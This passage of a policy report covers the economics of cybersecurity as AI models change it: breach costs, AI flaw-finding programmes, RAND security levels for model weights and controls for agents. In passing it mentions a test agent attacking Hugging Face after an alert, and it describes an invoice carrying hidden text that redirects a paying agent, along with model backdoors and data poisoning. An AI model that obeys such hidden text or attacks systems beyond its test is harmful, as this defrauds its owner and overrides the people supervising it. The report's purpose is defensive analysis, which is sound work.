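The result weakens the case that firms underinvest in protecting financial data, because their shareholders already stand to lose a great deal. It strengthens the case that firms underinvest in preventing other kinds of attack, where shareholders may lose little even if outsiders lose a lot. The PaperCut attacker, for example, collected passwords and system secrets, which criminals can use against other companies. But investors do react to some of these attacks. Crosignani and colleagues report that the share prices of NotPetya's direct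 victims fell by about 5% on average after the companies disclosed the damage.

The 2018 paper also found that successful attacks were more common at firms whose boards paid less attention to risk management. Better risk management may prevent some attacks, but firms with inattentive boards may also be weak in other ways.

### The price of an AI-enabled breach

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports an average cost of $6 million for breaches in which attackers used AI, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The figures come from a study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducted for IBM.

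The extra $1 million may have little to do with AI. Energy and financial firms suffered the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks, and breaches at financial firms cost $6.3 million on average. If attackers use AI mostly against organisations where any breach is expensive, AI-enabled breaches will cost more even if AI adds nothing to the cost. Victims may also notice AI more readily in some attacks, such as a deepfake phone call, than in others.

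Another IBM figure comes closer to testing for underinvestment. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less on average at organisations that used AI and automation for security. Even if the tools caused the whole difference, a buyer would need to know the chance of a breach and the price of the tools. Tools priced at $500,000 a year would not be worth buying at a 10% yearly risk of a breach, when they would save $193,000 a year, but they would be at a 30% risk, when they would save $579,000. The organisations that bought the tools may also have been better run already. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of product its findings favour.

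In *Who Pays?*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-powered attacks. Rich firms are more attractive targets, but they can pay for better defences and are more likely to get access to the strongest models. Anthropic initially gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and later expanded this to about 200. Surnow's forecast is plausible, but she doesn't measure how losses have been distributed so far.

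### How firms secure the AI they use

Three large surveys give very different impressions of how well firms protect their AI systems. The third is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives and experts in 92 countries | 64% assess the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier | The Forum |
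| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | 40% use access controls on AI models and data | IBM |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI have security practices for it | UK government |

Much of the difference comes from the samples. The World Economic Forum surveyed 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives, who are likely to work for organisations that take security seriously. The British sample represents all businesses with computers or an online presence, most of them very small. It also includes firms that are only considering AI, which may not need security practices yet. Another 38% of the British group planned to introduce such practices within a year, while 31% had no plans.

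The Forum's 64% figure also includes organisations that assess a tool only once, which account for 24 percentage points of it. A single assessment is a weak safeguard for an AI agent, because the developer can later change the underlying model and the owner can connect the agent to new tools.

None of these headline questions was specifically about agents. IBM's most relevant finding is that fewer than half of organisations actively secure "non-human identities", the accounts that software, including AI agents, uses to log in to other systems.

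IBM also reports that about one in five organisations had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications, and that 92% of these lacked proper AI access controls. The 92% alone doesn't show that access controls help, because most of the other organisations might lack them too. Combining it with the 40% figure gives a rough comparison. Out of 100 organisations, 60 would have no access controls and 40 would have some. About 18 of the 60 (30%) would have suffered an attack on their AI, compared with about 2 of the 40 (5%).

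The difference is large, but the two figures may come from questions that define access controls differently. People are also more likely to judge their controls inadequate after a breach. The previous year's figure, in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), was 97%, and the small improvement could be due to chance.

### What AI developers spend

The surveys don't report results for AI developers separately. Accounting rules generally don't require companies to list security spending as its own item, so audited accounts would not normally show it. A developer could publish a figure, but outsiders would need to know what it included, since money spent on isolating tests, for example, might count as either security or research.

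One of the few concrete numbers is that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its test incidents. If we assume, for illustration, that each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, their work costs $75 million a year. The 150 figure doesn't show how many people already worked on security, or how many of those moved went to security rather than to reliability or privacy.

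The move is still evidence about the value of extra spending, because Anthropic gave up product work to make it. Its managers evidently thought extra protection was worth more to the company than what those engineers would otherwise have built. They may have underestimated the danger earlier, or the incidents may have given them information they could not reasonably have had before. Their decision also doesn't show that Anthropic now spends enough to protect outsiders.

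Independent ratings could make up for some of the missing financial data. A rating based on published policies mainly measures what a company promises, so raters would learn more if they could inspect systems and try to break in. Known security failures also provide evidence. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos and a leak of source code for Anthropic's Claude. Both suggest weaknesses in Anthropic's protection, but a failure doesn't show that preventing it would have been worth the cost.

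OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert, so more spending would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A clear rule about who could stop a test might have helped more than another monitoring tool.

### Other reasons for weak security

Some firms spend little on security because they have little to lose. DSIT and the Home Office found that, among British businesses that had experienced a breach or attack, the median cost of their most disruptive one was £0 and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Given these figures, a small shop might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

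However, the median is a poor guide to rare disasters. If 99 breaches cost nothing and the hundredth costs £1 million, the median is zero but the average is £10,000. DSIT and the Home Office acknowledge that a survey of this size can't measure extreme costs reliably. The figures also leave out most of the harm to customers and suppliers, because respondents estimated only the cost to their own organisation.

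Uncertainty can justify delay, particularly if a firm expects AI security products to improve soon, but it is a weaker excuse for neglecting familiar precautions. Only 34% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and only 15% review the risks from their immediate suppliers. An employee of one medium-sized company told interviewers that it had bought a customer database without multi-factor authentication (a second check beyond a password), even though he or she had already raised the problem, so ignorance can't explain the purchase. The company may have judged the risk correctly for itself, but its customers would also be harmed if somebody stole their data.

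Other firms seem to respond to new information. In May 2026, Ponemon resurveyed 456 of the organisations from IBM's study, and 85% said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do. In the original study, 64% had planned to spend more after their own breach. This could mean that firms had underestimated the danger, or that the danger had grown.

Plans to spend more are common anyway. PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 78% of organisations already expected their security budgets to rise. Neither survey shows whether the planned increases happened or what they achieved.

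Money also buys less protection if too few people are available to do the work. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 85% of organisations that considered themselves insufficiently resilient lacked the skills or staff they needed, compared with 22% of those that considered themselves highly resilient. Among small organisations, 46% reported a lack of skills, against 29% of large ones.

A firm that reports a shortage of security staff may be unwilling to pay the going salary. But if every firm raised its offer at once, many would only hire staff away from each other, and total protection would rise slowly until more people had trained. Until then, a subsidy for security budgets could mostly raise salaries. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by reassigning engineers it already employed, but a small business with one IT contractor can't do that.

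There is stronger evidence that firms spend money on the wrong things than there is about how much they should spend. About half of the organisations in IBM's study use AI agents to detect and contain attacks, but only 18% use them to find and manage vulnerabilities. The most common causes of attacks on AI systems were compromised connections or add-ons and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Only 37% of the breached organisations encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit. Some of these firms could probably improve their security without a larger budget, though IBM has a commercial interest in favouring more AI in security.

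A controlled trial could help separate these explanations. A large manufacturer could pay for extra security at a randomly chosen half of its suppliers, then compare the two groups' breaches and losses, including those of their customers. If the losses fell by more than the programme cost, the suppliers had been spending too little. If the money mainly raised salaries or paid for tools that nobody used, a bigger budget would not have solved the problem.

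## Results of programmes that use AI to find and repair software flaws

Using AI to find and repair software flaws is an obvious candidate for extra security spending, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. But the owner has to get the repair onto every machine that runs the software, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.

### From a suspected flaw to a safe machine

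The defender's work has six steps:

1. Discovery: somebody notices a possible flaw.
2. Verification: somebody reproduces it, checks that it is real and new, and judges how serious it is.
3. Disclosure: the finder tells the software's maintainer in private and usually sets a date for publishing the details.
4. Repair: the maintainer writes a patch and tests it.
5. Release: the maintainer publishes the repaired version.
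6. Installation: each user installs it.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws the most. A model can also help verify a flaw by trying to trigger it and help repair it by drafting a patch, but Shivam notes in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that each step after discovery still needs people.

Faster discovery can leave a defender worse off if the attacker gets it too. Suppose both start looking for the same flaw on the same day, and each takes 60 days to find it. The defender then needs 5 days to verify the flaw, 14 to repair it and 30 to get the repair installed, for a total of 109 days. The attacker needs another 60 days to write an exploit, so the defender finishes 11 days ahead. If AI cuts the time for searching and exploit-writing by 90%, the defender finishes in 55 days, about half the original time, but the attacker finishes in 12, which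 is 43 days earlier. Even if verification and repair took no time, the 30 days for installation would leave the defender 24 days behind.

The defender can avoid this race by searching for flaws before release, when most attackers don't have the program yet. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser before releasing it. However, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), many of the flaws Mythos has found are 10 to 15 years old, so anyone running an older version of an affected program still has to update.

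### Early results from DARPA and Google

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked on common open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

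The competition is a good baseline because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could count the ones the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. But the $152 figure leaves out the cost of building the systems, the time maintainers need to review a patch, and the time users need to install it.

Google uses Big Sleep to look for software flaws and CodeMender to write repairs, which Google's researchers check before submitting them. CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in the six months before Google announced it in October 2025, but that count doesn't show whether anyone would have exploited the flaws. One Big Sleep result from July 2025 may be better evidence of harm prevented. Google had signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program found on most phones, and Big Sleep helped to identify the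 flaw in time for a repair.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview before other developers had equally capable models. Roughly 200 organisations have access, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that later additions extended the project to sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*.

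The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within the first weeks. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), doesn't give a total of how many they repaired. There is much more information about the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

The table combines the May figures with later counts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also reports the May figures. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of individual flaws. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) covers September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his update for November. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000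 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, per ledger | Fixed, per Anthropic's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | – | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 | – |
| 30 November | – | 5,087 | – | 629 |

By the end of November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the possible flaws reported to them, based on Anthropic's total. The ledger gives 4% for the start of the month, but Garrity found that it had been missing fixes in September, so 12% is probably closer. Anthropic says its own count may also be too low, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Critics often divide the fixes by everything the model found, which gives 0.6% for 2 November, but this is a poor measure of repair because most of the possible flaws had never reached a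 maintainer.

Fixes are falling further behind reports, which is more worrying than either percentage. Between early September and the end of November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 2,800, but the number of fixes grew by only 208. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost five years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

Many flaws wait for verification before maintainers hear of them. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Work on a serious flaw doesn't take long when it goes well, and in May it took two weeks on average.

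Claude also overrates the severity of its findings. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard case because people have searched it for flaws for years, but Stenberg still had to spend time on the false reports.

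Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Duplicates take up maintainers' time, but they don't necessarily contradict the claim, since a flaw that someone else has already reported can still be real. Excluding duplicates, 5,276 of 5,695 findings, or 93%, have not been withdrawn.

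Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although an "issue" may be much smaller than an exploitable flaw. The difference in repair speed fits the economic argument about free riding on open-source software.

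Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that doesn't excuse a ledger and a dashboard that show different numbers of repaired flaws.

It is also unclear how many attacks the repairs prevented. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the list by mid-November. If the 629 repaired flaws were typical, attackers would have used one or two of them. The true number could be higher, because some exploitation goes unnoticed and Anthropic chose important software to scan.

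### Daybreak and help for essential services

OpenAI's Daybreak, launched in May 2026, is meant to reduce maintainers' work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers from OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits review findings before passing them on, and help write the patches. By August, OpenAI had reported 858 findings in 41 projects, 263 patches and 143 patches accepted by maintainers.

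The accepted patches amount to about 17% of the findings, compared with 12% for Glasswing. These shares can't be compared closely, because OpenAI's 858 findings include some that nobody had validated, and the projects were different. Sending a tested patch with each report is still a sensible response to the shortage of maintainers' time. Anthropic also includes a patch with its reports where it can.

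In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion to defenders with small budgets, including water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this is credit for OpenAI's own products. It therefore probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, and a water company can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old controller. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the company wants defenders to use the credit within six months. OpenAI also offers training and technical support, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that these organisations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. Six months is not long for them to learn a new tool and act on what it finds.

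Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began on 8 October 2026, addresses the staff shortage more directly. It provides engineers, models and research on attackers to those who protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the programme works through established security companies. Its 11 partners include CrowdStrike and Hitachi. When announcing the programme, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Separately, StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic is offering credits to state, local and tribal governments, including up to $100,000 for each smaller government.

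It is too early to judge these programmes by their results, and finding flaws may not be the main difficulty in critical infrastructure. Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026) explains that operators can't easily shut down essential systems, so they struggle to install patches that require it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

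### Attackers who read the patches

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after it is patched, as exploit_agent did. If the new version checks the length of a file name and the old one did not, the old version probably mishandles long names. An attacker then knows which part of the program to examine and what input to try. Attackers have even more time with open-source software, because the repair often appears in the project's public code before users receive a version that includes it.

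Attackers were getting faster at exploiting flaws well before the latest AI models. Mandiant estimated that they took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Mandiant's average covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, so most patches are less urgent than these figures suggest, but a month is far too slow for the flaws that attackers want. In November 2026, after attackers had started using a password flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH, CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair it.

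There are also far more patches to install. Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. According to Hackaday, Microsoft credits AI for the volume. Administrators can't safely install everything at once, because patches can break systems. In April, a Windows security update could send some servers into a restart loop, and Microsoft issued another update to correct it.

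One answer is to begin with the flaws on CISA's list, which are few, but a flaw goes on the list only after someone has exploited it. The list gave other organisations a useful warning when attackers needed weeks to reach most of their victims. It helps less against an attacker who can reach hundreds of organisations in a day. Another answer is to test patches less. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished checking them. This option would suit a server exposed to the internet better than one that controls a hospital ward.

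Some repairs are slow even when everyone agrees they are urgent. Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, leaked in November 2026 before its planned announcement. Hackaday explains that companies had to replace the Java software everywhere, including the copies packed inside individual applications, and that the tools that normally list a program's vulnerable components did not detect it.

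Organisations that find flaws are also giving maintainers less time to fix them. Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that 90 days made sense only while nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. The OpenSSH developers have seen several cases of another researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified.

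The argument for a deadline is sound if attackers are also finding these flaws, but a deadline doesn't increase the number of maintainers. A volunteer who can handle three reports a week needs 15 weeks to get through 45. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic could publish flaws that nobody has had time to repair. It says it will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending large batches, and that promise may matter more than the deadline.

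### Preventing a whole class of flaws

Java4Shell is a memory-safety flaw. Certain malformed input makes the program write 64 bytes where it should write at most two, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. In languages such as C and C++, programmers must prevent such errors themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent them automatically in ordinary code, either by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when it tries to write in the wrong place.

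Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. That year, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The share fell to 24% by 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google estimated in 2025 that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. Google took other precautions during the same years, so the languages may not account for all of the improvement, but a difference that large would be hard to explain without them.

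Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws are most common in new code, and people gradually find and repair those in old code, so writing new code in a different language has a large effect. AI may weaken the case for leaving old code alone, because Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Memory-safe languages also have limits. Java is one, but Java4Shell was in hand-tuned machine code underneath it, where the language's checks don't apply. No programming language stops an AI agent from obeying instructions in a hostile e-mail, either. Still, preventing a flaw avoids the work of verifying it, writing a patch and installing it, which are the steps AI has sped up least.

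### Who gains in the long run

Defenders could gain a lasting advantage because developers can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every user. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) expect AI to reduce attackers' current advantage if the operators of essential services adopt it quickly enough.

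Rediscovery helps this case in one respect, because if similar models tend to find the same flaws, repairing what a defender's model finds removes much of what an attacker's model would have found. An attacker could easily find other flaws after a few thousand repairs if two searches rarely found the same ones. However, the attacker may later get a better model. In Mozilla's Firefox results, Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. A clean scan does not rule out flaws that a better model could find, so developers will have to keep scanning as models improve.

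The case against is mostly that better models help only attackers when nobody will repair the software or its users won't install the repair. Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years. SonicWall has told customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls immediately, but those who can't afford to may keep using the old ones. Maintainers of free software often work unpaid.

The gap between well-maintained and neglected software will probably widen. Browsers, phones and large cloud services have paid engineers and can update themselves, so they could well become harder to attack than they were before AI. Factory controllers, cheap routers and small free libraries could become easier to attack, and some patches for other products will show attackers where to look for flaws in these systems.

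### Selling protection against one's own products

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing models that can find and exploit flaws, and then offering subsidised protection to the organisations those models had exposed. The newspaper also warns that customers may find it hard to leave a supplier once their defences depend on it.

Anthropic argued in June that other developers would probably have models with comparable hacking abilities within six to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards, so it was better to give defenders a head start than to wait. It also held Mythos Preview back from general release, which a company that only wanted to frighten people into buying would not do.

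Chinese open-weight models have done well on hacking tests, which supports the prediction about rivals. But every developer can make the same argument about every other, and together they may bring the danger forward by years. Even a developer that couldn't have prevented the danger might owe something to the people who have to deal with it. Credits for its own products are a convenient way to meet that obligation, because they also win customers. Anthropic promised $4 million in cash at Glasswing's launch, about 4% of its total commitment, although maintainers' time has turned out to be among the project's greatest needs.

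## Estimates of the protection AI developers and users would need

Engineering assessments estimate how much protection is needed by starting with an attacker and working out which measures would stop it. The money or credits a company pledges for security depend on what it is willing to give, which may have little to do with that need. Much of the assessment work concerns the theft of model weights. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, but someone who stole such a model's weights would pay only to run it.

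### A scale from amateurs to states

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the five-level scale that later proposals have adopted. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. With their help it identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere, though not necessarily against AI companies.

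The list is long because a defence against one route often doesn't block another. Strong encryption doesn't help if an engineer leaves a less protected copy of the weights on another server. Some routes are also cheap to use. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

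| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying the weights difficult, monitoring for insider threats | Two |
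| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers | Eight |

A developer at SL3 assumes that the attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or with an employee's login. Few people can reach the weights, and those who can must use software that lets them run the model but not easily copy it. At SL4, the developer stops relying on software alone at the most important points and also uses confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection unless customers are using the model. The developer must also accept longer breakdowns, because nobody may plug in an outside device to find the fault.

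The extra layers help only if they are independent. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each one, two layers would let through 1% of attempts, four would let through 0.01%, and eight would let through one in 100 million. But if one administrator could switch off all eight, and an attacker had a 1% chance of bribing that person, the overall chance of theft would be about 1%.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large:

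time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

A terabyte of weights would leave in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would stretch this to 93 days, giving the developer more time to notice. However, a model with many customers might produce 100 billion tokens a day. At four bytes each, the limit would have to allow 400 gigabytes a day, enough to leak the terabyte in two and a half days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful. Both views are reasonable if the supporters had a research system in mind and the critics a commercial service.

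### Why companies can't reach SL5 alone

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Standard commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so developers would need equipment that did not yet exist.

Companies also have weak reasons to pay for this protection. Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, gives an example in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

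Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what such protection might look like. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing infrastructure.

The draft puts research and training on an isolated network. Within that network, the model weights are kept in smaller "enclaves" that run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other protection failed. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect any link between buildings, so a flaw in one product isn't enough to expose the data. Nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas.

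Some of these protections conflict with how developers work now. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres, but large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether that would work. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. The chips also need work. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, protection of the model's memory depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to withstand physical attack.

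The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is sensible preparation for dangers developers can foresee, but six months would be slow if a developer discovered a dangerous ability in a model it had already trained, because a thief could steal the weights in the meantime.

RAND has since revised part of its judgement. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that developers could build SL5 facilities with existing technology if the facilities only ran finished models. The software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be very limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Training is harder to protect because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in data. RAND bases its conclusion on an engineering argument, not a working SL5 building, and recommends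 detailed design and prototyping as the next step. MATS, a research training programme, says in its profile of Thiergart that her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what would be enough for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations.

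### What developers have promised, and who checks

Nevo compared two developers' public commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Companies revise their commitments, so this comparison may be out of date.

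Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows some interest but doesn't commit either company to adopting it. Even a commitment wouldn't show what a company has installed. RAND wrote in July 2026 that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of a related scale, a guess that an inspection could confirm or refute.

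Inspectors need a standard to inspect against, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. General standards leave gaps, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the amount of data that AI systems move, and civilian standards rarely deal adequately with the risk of a skilled spy picking up signals that equipment gives off.

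That gap is beginning to close. NIST has drafted SP 800-239, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes as an analysis of the threats that future guidelines must address. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July also lists a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft. A standard for SL3 may be more useful in the near term than one for SL5, because it covers attacks by criminals and insiders and more companies could meet it.

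The SL5 draft is a weak basis for outside checks because it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit a facility. Refusing accreditation may delay an important product, so customers and governments would have good reason to want someone outside the company to make the decision.

### Losing a model without a break-in

When RAND wrote its 2024 report, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had already leaked. RAND cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A developer can't recall leaked weights, but it can more easily stop unauthorised use of a model it still hosts, such as the reported misuse of Mythos.

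An attacker can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The imitation may lack abilities the questions didn't cover.

RAND's measures against distillation include limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make. If an attacker needs 10 million answers and each account can request 10,000, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts. That is inconvenient but not prohibitive for a company or a state, particularly when criminals sell stolen access. Keeping the model on an isolated network prevents outsiders from distilling it because they can't query it, but customers can't use it either. Most of RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

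A rival may also want the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the methods. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent employees from passing on methods they remember.

Measures that protect model weights from theft don't stop sabotage. A developer could keep its weights secret and still sell a model with someone else's backdoor in it. Stealing a model requires copying out terabytes of data, but sabotaging one may take only a small change, such as adding the 250 documents used in the poisoning experiment. *AI Integrity* (2026) therefore proposes separate standards for protecting models against tampering, using the same classes of attacker.

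### An agent that pays suppliers

Protecting a model's weights does little for a customer whose agent follows instructions in a stranger's e-mail. Six government agencies from five countries addressed that problem in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, and the US National Security Agency was another contributor.

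In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent manages purchasing and has broad access to e-mail, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the agent's access and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them.

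A simpler agent can show what each measure contributes. It reads e-mailed invoices, checks them against the company's orders, and pays them. An attacker sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with hidden text that tells the agent to replace the supplier's bank details and pay at once.

| Measure | How the company applies it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own key and doesn't borrow a clerk's login | An impostor without the key who poses as the agent | The real agent acting on hidden text |
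| Least privilege | The agent can pay registered accounts but can't edit them | Payment to the attacker's new account | False or inflated invoices from a registered supplier |
| Isolation | A model without tools reads the invoice and passes on only the amount and order number | Hidden text reaching the part that pays | A wrong amount in the right format |
| Limited network access | The agent can reach only the mail and accounting systems | Sending contracts to an attacker's website | Leaks through permitted e-mail |
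| Logging | The agent's actions go into a record it can't change | Erasing the evidence | The payment itself |
| Human approval | A person releases large or unusual payments | A large fraud, if that person checks the invoice | Small frauds and careless approval |

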